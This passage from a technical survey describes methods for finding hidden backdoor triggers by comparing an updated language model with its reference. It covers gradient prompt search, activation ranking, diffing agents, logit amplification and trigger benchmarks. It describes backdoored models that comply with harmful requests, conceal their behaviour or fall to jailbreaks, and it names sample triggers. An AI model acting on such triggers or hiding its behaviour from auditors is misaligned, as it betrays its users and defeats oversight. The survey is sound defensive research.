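If U and R are equal, the logarithm, D and the difference are all zero, so both rates are zero for every token. The backward pass multiplies these rates by further numbers on the way to the one-hot vectors, so the gradient there is also zero. This happens whenever the two models agree on the current prompt, even if they would respond very differently to a new word.

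The signed log-probability difference for a token v, or S(v), doesn't have this problem because it can be negative, so zero is not its minimum. Its gradient is the gradient of log U(v) minus that of log R(v), which is zero only if a small change to the prompt affects both log-probabilities in the same way.

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and both models give each 50%. A change of size s to the prompt raises the logit of "yes" by 3s in the updated model and by s in the reference. For small s, the signed difference for "yes" is about s, while the KL divergence is about s²/2:

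| Size of change | Signed difference for "yes" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00005 |

When the change shrinks tenfold, the signed difference shrinks about tenfold, but the divergence shrinks a hundredfold. DIVA avoided the problem in the same way, by maximizing a difference between two probabilities.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) dealt with a zero gradient in a related setting. Its method looks for the small change to an input that most alters a single model's output, measured by KL divergence from the output on the original input. With no change, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the method uses the curvature, which describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. It takes a small step in a random direction, where the gradient is no longer zero, and uses the gradient there to find a direction in which the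 divergence grows faster. One round of this was enough for good results on several benchmarks.

A prompt search could do something similar by replacing one token at random and computing the gradient at the new prompt. It could also draw a token v from the updated model's distribution and follow the gradient of S(v) for a few steps before switching to D. Neither method has a published test in this setting.

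In practice, an update changes most weights at least slightly, so exact agreement is rare. If D is 0.01 nats on an ordinary prompt, there is a gradient, and its small size doesn't matter because GCG uses it only to rank token replacements. But the ranking may then reflect only the ordinary differences between the models. GCG computes D exactly for each candidate it tests, so it can still find a good replacement by luck, but this is much less likely if a trigger needs several tokens at once.

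### Restarts and starting prompts

The starting prompt strongly affects the result of a search. Thompson and colleagues ran the same search 60 times from different random prompts, looking for text that activates one neuron in a 12-billion-parameter model. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search only once might have concluded that the neuron barely responds to anything. Chance also affects the result when the starting prompt stays the same, and when Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG this way, the results typically varied by 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text.

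Restarts are the simplest remedy. If one run in 50 reaches a particular trigger, 100 independent runs have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of reaching it at least once. If only one run in a million reaches it, no practical number of restarts will help, and the search needs better starting prompts.

Fluent starting prompts seem to work better than random tokens. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, a model-written starting prompt beat a random one in 62% of comparisons. Their method, ADAPT, builds prompts from likely next words in several separate beam searches, then improves them with GCG-style replacements. It keeps each search's prompts in a separate group so that minor variations of one prompt can't crowd out the rest. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 features. Some of these features respond to only one particular word, so activating them is more like finding a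 hidden trigger than like eliciting a target text, whose probability changes slightly with every replacement.

With two checkpoints, the search could also start from prompts on which they already disagree, which avoids the zero gradient. One possible source is the positions that Kempf and colleagues ranked by divergence, using the conversation up to each position as a starting prompt. The Jane Street post describes a related attempt on a smaller model, which used the tokens with the highest divergence from its base model as seeds for a different kind of search. The candidates produced nothing unusual. Such seeds may lead back to the differences that were already easy to see. Prompts resembling the new training data might be a better choice for a developer, who knows what went into the update. Some restarts should begin far from both kinds of prompt.

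### Evolutionary prompt optimization

Thompson and colleagues' method, evolutionary prompt optimization or EPO, adds a fluency penalty to GCG. For a prompt x it maximizes

f(x) − λ · H(x),

where f is the quantity of interest (D, in a search for disagreement), H is the average negative log-probability of the prompt's tokens under a language model, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The right λ is hard to know in advance, so EPO tries several at once. It keeps a population of prompts, one for each value of λ. The paper's experiments used eight, with λ from 0.1 to 10. At each step, EPO makes 32 variations of every prompt by GCG-style replacement. It then pools all 256 variations and picks the best one for each λ, so a variation of the prompt for one λ can be selected for another. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

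The search produces prompts that range from readable to effective. One run looked for prompts that make "dog" the most likely next word without containing it. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" put the logit of "dog" 0.97 above that of the next most likely token, with an H of 4.5 nats. A nearly unreadable prompt beginning "canine reading Bh triv" had a lead of 4.62 and an H of 9.8 nats. With λ = 1, the readable prompt scores higher, at −3.5 against −5.2. With λ = 0.1, the unreadable one does, at 3.6 against 0.5.

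EPO's settings assume that f and H are on a similar scale, which suits this search because D and H are both in nats. The model that rates fluency must have the same tokenizer as the models being compared, so the reference is an obvious choice. Using the updated model instead might penalize a planted trigger less if that model had memorized the trigger during training.

Whether the fluency term helps depends on the goal. Cardoso and colleagues added it to GCG with four different weights, and higher weights led to lower activations. With λ = 1, people also found the prompts no easier to interpret. In their main comparison, GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63% of features, though they let GCG optimize six prompts independently, while EPO divided its effort among different levels of fluency. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) counted only prompts within a range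 of H typical of human writing. EPO then beat GCG on 92% of features, largely because most of GCG's prompts fell outside the range. ADAPT increases the fluency penalty gradually, so that the early search is almost free of it, a compromise that seems worth copying.

### Changing several tokens at once

EPO and GCG both get stuck when an improvement requires two replacements that don't help separately. Suppose a tokenizer splits "axolotl" into "axo" and "lotl". To put this word in a prompt, the search must add one half first, which makes the prompt less fluent without necessarily increasing the objective. Trying all pairs of replacements isn't feasible, because a 20-token prompt has 190 pairs of positions, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens then gives about 195 billion double replacements.

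EPO's restarts help a little. Every 30 steps, EPO discards all but one prompt, chosen with a random λ, and rebuilds the population from it. Graham and colleagues used other models to make larger changes. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o writes new variations of the current prompts every 50 steps. In EPO-Inpainting, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the objective, along with a random selection of the others, and a second language model fills the gaps. The gradient search then continues from the results.

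EPO-Assist beat ordinary EPO on 57% of features, and EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60%. Both still got stuck in many cases, and ordinary EPO recovered few of the planted triggers in the benchmark. EPO-Assist would be easy to use with two checkpoints, since it needs only the prompts. EPO-Inpainting needs a score for each token. D doesn't provide this directly, but deleting the tokens one at a time and measuring how much D falls would give a rough substitute.

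The program in the Jane Street post also uses simpler changes. It replaces several tokens in one candidate, inserts or deletes tokens at random, and sometimes accepts a slightly worse prompt early in the search. The post reports that such changes sped up the search but doesn't give their separate effects.

### Tokenizers and re-encoding

If an update changes the tokenizer, the two-model algorithm doesn't work as described. The two models' gradients refer to different lists of tokens, so the program can't add them, and it can't compute KL by comparing the next-token distributions entry by entry. The program can instead propose replacements using the updated model's gradient, convert each candidate to text, and give both models that text in their own tokens. It can then use the sampled estimate of the divergence over whole answers, with each model scoring the answers in its own tokens. This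 method is noisier and slower. If an update only adds a few tokens, for instance to mark the start of a tool's output, it is easier to leave them out of the search and test them separately.

Even with a single tokenizer, the tokens the search finds can change when the prompt is written as text, as a user would type it, and tokenized again. Suppose the search places the token "trig" next to the token "ger". Together they read "trigger", which the tokenizer may encode as one token. The models then receive a different input, and the divergence may disappear. Some tokens also stand for only part of a character, such as a Chinese character or an emoji. They may not form valid text on their own, in which case the tokenizer can't recover them from the written prompt.

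*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* deals with this in two ways. It excludes about 2% of a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens because those tokens don't convert properly to text on their own. It also converts each candidate to text and back, and keeps it only if the tokens stay the same. The two-model search should run this second check between steps 4 and 5, so that it doesn't run forward passes on prompts nobody can type. The check should cover the whole input, including the formatting that the chat software adds, because a token at the edge of the prompt can merge with the formatting next to it.

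## What other searches find divergent prompts?

A gradient search for prompts on which two models disagree builds each prompt token by token. Other methods rank existing prompts, have a language model write new ones, or find the payload first and then look for its trigger. Depending on the method, the result is a prompt, an output or only a clue. Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers altered on purpose and then compared with the originals. This is close to comparing an update with its reference, except that the researchers knew what they had planted.

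### Ranking existing prompts

In a ranking, ordinary differences between the models can crowd out the interesting ones, as happened when Kempf and colleagues ranked positions by KL divergence and found mostly formatting. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, tries to remove the ordinary differences first. It trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model on benign prompts by minimizing

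average over prompts x of Σ ‖ C_l(x) − S_l(x) ‖², summed over every layer l.

Here C_l(x) and S_l(x) are the clean and suspect models' activations at layer l, read at the last token of the prompt. Only the clean model's weights change. Afterwards, each prompt in a separate pool gets the score

s(x) = Σ [ 1 − cos( C_l(x), S_l(x) ) ], summed over every layer l,

which is zero when the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer. Neither model has to write an answer.

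A developer could use the vetted reference as the clean model. The extra training would then absorb whatever the update changed on ordinary prompts, such as formatting, and leave the changes that depend on something rare. But it would also absorb any harmful change that appears on ordinary prompts, so the developer would still need to compare the updated model with the original reference.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 12 models of seven to nine billion parameters, using a pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts from instructions that mentioned no backdoor, and later rated how relevant each group was to each model's hidden behaviour. They scored each ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as those groups move down the list. The eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16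 to 0.31 for a random order. The method works better when the clean model is closely related to the backdoored one; for two backdoored Qwen models, switching to a clean model from the Llama family reduced the score by 38% to 47%.

These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers specified a few of the groups by hand to be close to a trigger. They reasoned that any large collection would contain such prompts. That assumption is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain for rarer subjects.

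One test used no planted behaviour. The suspect model was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, and the clean model started from its base version. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the plain distance between activations instead of the cosine, the group about politically sensitive topics in China came first. The same group scored below average in a control comparison between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2. For a DeepSeek model, however, the ranking was barely better than chance.

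*PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia) looks for whole categories of prompts instead of scoring prompts one at a time. The method turns each prompt and its answer into a joint list of features. For each model, it computes a covariance matrix, which records how these features vary together across the pool, and then subtracts one model's matrix from the other's. The directions in which the difference is largest correspond to kinds of prompts that the two models answer differently. The method recovered known differences between text models and between image models, without repeated sampling for each prompt. But a covariance is an average over the pool, so a rare trigger would disappear in it, much as it does in the average divergence.

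### Why prompts near a trigger score highly

A ranking can point towards a trigger that isn't in the pool. The Harry Potter backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for the books. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three. For the model that responds to DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the top-ranked prompts included "you are now deployed". None of these prompts met the conditions for the payload.

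The suspect model has to check every prompt for its trigger so that it responds only when the trigger is present. Haselhorst and colleagues think their score mainly picks up this check, which the clean model never learned, rather than the payload. A prompt that contains part of the trigger sets off part of the check, so the suspect model's activations change even though its answer doesn't. The effect may be unusually strong in the backdoored models that the researchers trained themselves, because about half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses with normal answers. These examples forced the models to distinguish the exact trigger from similar text.

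Another of their backdoors had a two-part trigger: the user had to claim a position in the federal government and ask for an opinion on policy. Neither part reliably set off the backdoor alone, but prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored about three standard deviations above average, and so did prompts about education policy. A gradient search that maximized s(x) might therefore find one part and then the other, though nobody seems to have tried it.

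A trigger without meaning has no such neighbours. Two of the models comply with harmful requests that end with a memorized string like "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, bombs and threats, which suggests that somebody tampered with the models' refusals but doesn't reveal the string. Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain, because the clean model was a related model trained separately from the suspect models, and two such models would handle harmful requests somewhat differently even without tampering.

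### Letting a language model write the prompts

A search over a fixed pool can only find prompts that somebody put in it. Google DeepMind's diffing agent is a language model that writes its own prompts. Over up to ten rounds, it reads the two models' answers and decides what to ask next. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and then to report what differs and when the difference appears. The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with different starting prompts.

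A successful run produces an output and a description of the inputs that elicit it. In a comparison of two Gemini models, the agent reported that one often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while the other added them only if the user had mentioned self-harm. In another pair, one model's short stories about a "brave" member of some profession always had a male hero, often named Elias Thorne.

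To test the agent against known answers, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. They combined seven conditions with three behaviours. One instruction was to answer in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words, and one run identified it almost exactly, putting the limit at 175 to 180 characters. Another was to use British spelling if the prompt contained a spelling error. None of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling error, and one run reported only an irrelevant difference in how the models described themselves. In general, the agent was much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition.

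The researchers also ran a nearly identical agent that could question only the altered model. For this test they chose changes that would hardly look odd in isolation, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code. The agent with both models almost always scored higher. In one case, the altered model switched its indentation whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed the different indentation but not that animals triggered it. The agent with one model reported that nearly every dog and cat in the model's stories was called Barnaby, which may well have been true but was presumably also true of the unaltered model.

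An agent that compares two models can still miss the change that matters. Google DeepMind tried this approach on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is female, the same assumption that Kempf and colleagues' fixed prompts had failed to expose. The agent missed it too, though asking what to wear to a wedding would have been a good test. It reported instead that the altered model wrote shorter answers, dropped its code formatting, and no longer pointed out that it was an AI when users raised safety-critical matters. Spot checks supported several of these findings.

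Google DeepMind blames the altered model, because its training had side effects more noticeable than the intended change. This is partly fair, and a developer would want to know about the missing warnings. But real updates also change many things at once, so an agent that reports the most noticeable differences could miss a subtler one.

An agent that sees only answers also learns nothing from a near miss. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest having a language model read the highest- and lowest-ranked prompts and guess the trigger. It then writes some prompts that should contain the trigger and similar ones that should not. The program scores both kinds, samples answers to them, and returns the results for another guess. They have not tested this procedure, but it would give the language model a signal to follow before the payload appears.

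Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, use a more fixed procedure to compare image generators. Their program, CompCon, first gives both generators the same prompts and asks a vision-language model what appears more often in one generator's images. Suppose the answer is "flames". The program then looks for a description d of the prompts that bring out the flames:

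maximize the share of prompts written from d for which flames appear in the first generator's images but not in the second's.

This objective has no gradient, so CompCon uses an evolutionary search. A language model compares prompts that produced the difference with prompts that didn't, describes what sets them apart, and writes 25 new prompts from the description. The program generates the images, checks which prompts produced the difference, adds all 25 to the collection and repeats. At the end it keeps the description with the highest success rate. For the flames, which the generator PixArt produced and SDXL-Lightning did not, that description was "prompts about strong emotions", such as rage and grief.

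On a benchmark of 60 artificial differences, CompCon's best description scored 0.64 out of 1 after five rounds, compared with 0.59 after one round and 0.40 for a method based on word frequencies. The later rounds therefore helped only modestly. The first step matters most, and it can find a difference only if that difference already shows up on the starting prompts. CompCon also compares unrelated generators, which differ far more than an update and its reference usually do.

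### Finding the payload first

Several methods for language models begin by exaggerating the difference between the two models until the payload appears without the trigger. One is Goodfire's logit difference amplification, in which α sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference in logits. Suppose an update raised the odds of a token from one in a million to one in 10,000 and left the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. With α = 1, the odds rise by another factor of 100, to one in 100. With α = 2, the token becomes as likely as all the others together.

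Goodfire's test with bad medical advice used an α of only 0.3. When the researchers varied the share of bad advice in the training data, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it was especially useful when the share was small.

Another of Goodfire's experiments compared checkpoints from a real training run. Before reinforcement learning, the small model OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied once in 100 attempts. When the run was 5% complete, the model still refused every time without amplification, but with amplification it complied once in 25 attempts. The experiment is unusually relevant to checking updates because nobody had planted the change. However, the harm was mild ("Your birthday is meaningless"), and the researchers already had a prompt on which the models differed.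 Goodfire warns that amplified rates overestimate how often a behaviour occurs in normal use.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same arithmetic but remove the question and the chat formatting, letting the model continue from nothing or from a single word such as "The". The base model then does not strongly favor any continuation, so the effects of fine-tuning can dominate. To keep the text coherent, they exclude any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. They tested this on 20 models trained to believe invented facts, for example about baking or drug approval. For 16 of them, 50 continuations were enough for another language model to recover specific names, numbers or procedures. The outputs also repeatedly mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert who recurred in the model-written training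 documents.

Perplexity differencing, another method from 2026, needs no amplification. The fine-tuned model continues about 10,000 three-token openings taken from web text or code, always choosing the most likely next token. The program then ranks the continuations by

perplexity under the reference − perplexity under the fine-tuned model,

so the top of the list contains text that the fine-tuned model finds predictable and the reference does not. In tests on 76 altered models, the top continuations revealed the planted behaviour in the vast majority. When a backdoor's payload was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually came first, even though no opening contained the trigger. A comparison of a Qwen3 model with its base version brought up many passages about Chinese law and politics. The method failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is female.

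Adversarial decoding also amplifies differences in logits, to expose tokens that the model would normally be too unlikely to produce. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested it on the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. Adversarial decoding matched a method that keeps only the strongest component of each change to the weights. It also worked without the base model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead.

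In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on conversations demonstrating it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, which introduced the weight-based method, reports success rates of 85% to 98% on the document-trained models and 18% to 38% on the conversation-trained ones. This may be partly because documents teach a model to describe its behaviour as well as carry it out. Before any training to conceal their behaviour, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. A model with a planted backdoor or a behaviour learned by accident would probably be more like the conversation-trained models.

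Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' method of counting the tokens an update makes more likely, gives only a clue to which prompts diverge. Since it doesn't have to produce coherent text, it can use tokens too unlikely for amplification to bring out. A variant groups tokens that become more likely together. On a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, it separated the two subjects fairly well. It also found a third group, almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) stores the difference between a suspect model and its base in a trained prefix, which amplifies hidden preferences in the generated text.

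### From a payload to its trigger

A recovered payload solves the problem of the missing early signal. Write b for the payload's text, and U(b | x) and R(b | x) for the probabilities that the updated and reference models give to it after the prompt x. The search can now

maximize log U(b | x), subject to log R(b | x) ≤ c,

where the constant c keeps the payload improbable under the reference. To evaluate a prompt, the program appends b to it and runs each model once, which gives the probability of every token in b. The gradient can point towards the payload even at a prompt where the two models agree exactly.

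The limit on R is needed because many ordinary prompts can produce a given text. "Repeat the words I HATE YOU" would work on almost any model, including both of these, and so would break the limit. The search has to find a prompt that works only on the update. The search for triggers in the Jane Street puzzle also started from a known payload, but it used only one model.

If the payload has no fixed wording, as with insecure code, the program could average the objective over several amplified answers. A list of tokens from Diff Mining is too vague for this but can suggest subjects for starting prompts. Qin and colleagues found that knowing the payload doesn't guarantee success. A targeted search also finds only the trigger for the payload it is given, so it should only supplement the search for divergence.

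### Do the test models leak too easily?

All the payload-first methods depend on the payload, or some trace of it, leaking into unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual test models leak far more than realistic ones would. For each of 33 models fine-tuned on a single subject or task, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions made it produce text related to its fine-tuning. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model with a hidden preference for cats began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

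An AI agent that had this information and could send five prompts to both models identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that lacked the information but could send 50 prompts identified it for 39%. Minder and colleagues attribute the leak to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the leak. When the data contained equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, no agent identified the aim reliably, but some of the models also learned the false facts less well.

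This weakens several of the results above. Brzozowski and colleagues' 20 models come from the same collection, and perplexity differencing's success on 76 models is as much evidence that test models leak as that the method works. The objection applies less to Diff Mining, which still worked when Kocher and colleagues diluted the training data. It doesn't apply to the OLMo experiment, because that experiment used ordinary training.

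The objection also matters less when the update ends with narrow training. Minder and colleagues repeated their comparison using the base model, from before chat training, as the reference. The agent did about as well, so the narrow final stage was still detectable within a much larger overall change. A developer who fine-tunes a general model on medical records might therefore see a similar leak. For a broad update, it would be safer to assume that the payload stays hidden until its trigger appears. Researchers testing a divergence search could reproduce this condition by mixing unrelated data into the training set and discarding any test model if amplification can recover its payload without the trigger.

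## How often have searches found planted triggers?

Published success rates for these searches may count detection, elicitation or recovery. For the model that outputs "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars, detection means concluding that somebody has tampered with the model. Elicitation means getting it to write "I HATE YOU", whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Recovery means finding DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, or a prompt close enough for a person to work out the trigger.

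A search can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. BAIT detects backdoors by reconstructing the payload and never looks for the trigger, and the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues detected one backdoor with a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Eliciting the payload is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own, because a search can often produce the payload without using a backdoor. Zou and colleagues showed that GCG can make even an ordinary model output most given strings exactly.

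The information given to the searcher also matters. Most published tests supply a target but no reference, which is the opposite of what a developer checking an update has. Nobody seems to have tested a search for the prompts that maximize the divergence between a language model and its reference. The nearest attempts come from a puzzle that Jane Street ran in 2026.

### Image classifiers

Detection can work very well when the searcher has two models to compare and some idea of what to look for. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) set up detection as a game between two teams. One team trained two similar image classifiers, one on harmless data and the other on data that also contained a hidden harmful behaviour. The two performed almost equally well on harmless images. The other team had a clean model for comparison, but had to work out which of the two it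 was.

Methods based on adversarial attacks were right every time, whereas guessing would be right half the time, but they relied on hints from the first team. Other methods, such as adding noise or comparing the models' internals, gave mixed results. The game always included a compromised model, so it did not measure how often these methods would raise a false alarm about two clean ones. When the teams played with language models, few of the methods worked, and the successful audits needed a hint about the kind of input on which the model misbehaved.

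People have also recovered triggers from image classifiers. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the results of the lab's contest to find four secret triggers in one network by any means. Two entries named all four, two named three, and one named only one. The list covers only successful entries, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Competition

"Trojan" is another word for backdoor. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe a contest in which they came first with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and second with one of 6.9 billion. The organizers had fine-tuned each model to respond to 1,000 trigger sentences, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger, a sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap, produced a command that alters a system file.

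The entrants had almost every advantage. They received the weights of both the altered and the original model, the full list of payloads, and all the triggers for 20 of those payloads. They had to find the other 800 triggers, which was harder because the organizers had trained the models to resist standard search methods, including GCG.

The team's leaderboard scores for elicitation were 97% and 98%, and on its own machines it elicited every payload. Numerical differences between the two systems accounted for the gap. Tuning cut GCG's average time per payload from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics processor.

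The teams failed to recover the triggers. The organizers measured recovery by how closely the wording of the submitted prompts matched the true triggers. No team scored above 17%, and random text scored 14% to 16% because it shares some words with the triggers by chance.

Straznickas and colleagues then started GCG from the true triggers to see whether it would stay at them. In the smaller model, it stayed at only about a third and moved from the rest to other prompts that made the payload more likely. A search that maximized the payload's probability would therefore usually have left the true trigger even after finding it. The team tried changing the objective to favour the true triggers, without success, but it's unclear from the post whether any of these changes used the original model. Requiring the payload to stay improbable under the original model would have excluded prompts that work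 on both models, but not accidental triggers that work only on the altered one, and fine-tuning may have created many of those.

The team also found that searching for one payload's trigger was often much faster when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload instead of random or ordinary text. Sometimes it took only one to three steps. This surprised them, and they could only guess at the reason. If this holds elsewhere, a developer searching for divergence who finds one suspicious prompt may find others faster by starting some further searches from it.

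The competition didn't test detection, which the team thought was probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger.

### Passwords, headlines and audits

*ContextBench*, a benchmark by Graham and colleagues, includes ten language models with planted triggers. The searches aimed for a known behaviour, but their objective didn't compare the model with a reference.

Three of the models were versions of Gemma 2 2B that answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. Every search started from the same friendly greeting and ran for 50 steps, changing the prompt to make the wrong answers more likely. EPO found "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither method found either of the longer passwords.

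Graham and colleagues checked 50 prompts per method, so the difference between EPO and GCG is about one prompt and doesn't show that EPO is better. Even a 5.1% success rate is useful, because 100 independent runs would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.949^100) of finding the word at least once. For the two longer passwords, finding nothing in 50 prompts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but both methods failed on both passwords, which suggests that the rate is lower.

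Five more models came from a 2024 contest described in *Competition Report* (2024). They are versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret password. The organizers poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. The passwords were 5 to 11 tokens long, and EPO found no trigger longer than one token.

Another model writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after July 2023. GPT-4o rated how closely the prompts found by the searches resembled such headlines, from 0 to 10. EPO's prompts averaged 1.1 and GCG's scored 0. Both scores are low, but some of EPO's prompts referred to the war in Ukraine, the Russian politician Alexei Navalny or the company Meta, which only took that name in 2021. A person who read several of them might have guessed that the trigger involved recent news.

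The last model gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that somebody is auditing it. EPO failed completely on this model. GPT-4o saw each of EPO's prompts alongside three genuine triggers and picked out the artificial one every time. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognize the trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO maximize the classifier's output instead. The resulting prompts caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this method wouldn't work for an unknown backdoor. But the result suggests that the earlier failure was due more to the objective than to the optimizer.

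Some prompts produced the behaviour without the trigger. One told the model to "name an alphabet and all the letters", which distracted it from the science question. Another added a second question before the real one. Comparing the model with a reference should exclude most prompts like these, because they would distract the reference too. A third began "Japanese women embody and project strength" and caused wrong answers for no apparent reason. The fine-tuning could have accidentally created this trigger, or the prompt could work just as well on the original Gemma.

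### ToxScreen

The largest test so far is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models fine-tuned from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and giving very negative answers. Some triggers were fixed strings, such as "pls" or a sentence about the year, while others were related phrases, such as different ways of referring to Joe Biden. The searches were given the payload but no clean reference.

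Gradient search never recovered a trigger. GCG searched for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", but it found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. A variant that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks.

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the payload. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some failures are unsurprising, because not every backdoor worked. For example, the best trigger for negative answers in the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded only 5% of the time.

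These rankings show that a person could often recognize the trigger in a list, but not that the method would find the trigger without being given it. The candidates included the trigger by design, and Hughes and colleagues inserted each candidate at the position used in training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, testing every single-token trigger on 150 prompts would require 15 million answers. There are 10 billion possible two-token triggers, which is far too many to test.

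With a reference, a scan of single tokens could take much less compute, because it could compare only the two models' distributions for the first token of the answer. This takes one forward pass per model. Placing each of 100,000 tokens in front of ten prompts would take two million passes, about four times as many as a 500-step GCG run with two models. Such a scan seems a sensible first step before any gradient search, although it would miss triggers of several tokens and payloads that start later in the answer.

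False positives were common even among random tokens. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token also worked on 53%. In a model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. A trigger for compliance in another model ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, so the scan may still detect tampering even when it can't identify the trigger.

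To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they also measured how each candidate affects the part of the model that handles refusal. Let B be a number, computed from the activations, that says how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. B depends on the weights θ and the input x. The method computes

σ₁(x) = the largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x.

This measures how sharply a change in the input alters the weights' influence on refusal. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and make σ₁ drop, whereas a jailbreak would leave more of the mechanism working. They therefore divided the value with a candidate c in the prompt by the value without it:

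ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c) / σ₁(x).

Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. Like the simpler ranking, the scan can find only triggers that are among its candidates.

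The post also argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. One reason it gives is that every model has many harmless triggers, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, but comparing the model with a reference would screen out most of these. Hughes and colleagues considered a clean reference unrealistic, even for an employee of a leading AI company. That may be true if an attacker could have tampered with every earlier checkpoint, but it isn't true for an update to a version the company has already vetted.

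Their results suggest that a reference would help. For each backdoor, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. When they ranked tokens on the clean models, none stood out in the way the strongest triggers for mislabelling had. The clean and backdoored models also differed by up to ten percentage points on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark, while other abilities changed little, which was another sign of tampering. However, a real reference would differ more from the backdoored model than these clean models do, because it lacks the harmless part of the update as well as the backdoor. Comparing it with the updated model would therefore produce more irrelevant differences.

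### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, Jane Street invited the public to find hidden triggers in three language models with 671 billion parameters each, and provided a smaller warmup model. Entrants could send prompts to the large models, see the answers and activations, and download the weights of all four models. Jane Street didn't name the original models, but entrants soon identified them as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both publicly available. The puzzle was closer to checking an update than the other tests were, because entrants had a reference but didn't know what the triggers would make the models do.

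Jane Street announced the results in May. One entrant summarizes them in the post *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Kruger (2026) writes in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that there were about 100 entrants.

| Model | Planted trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
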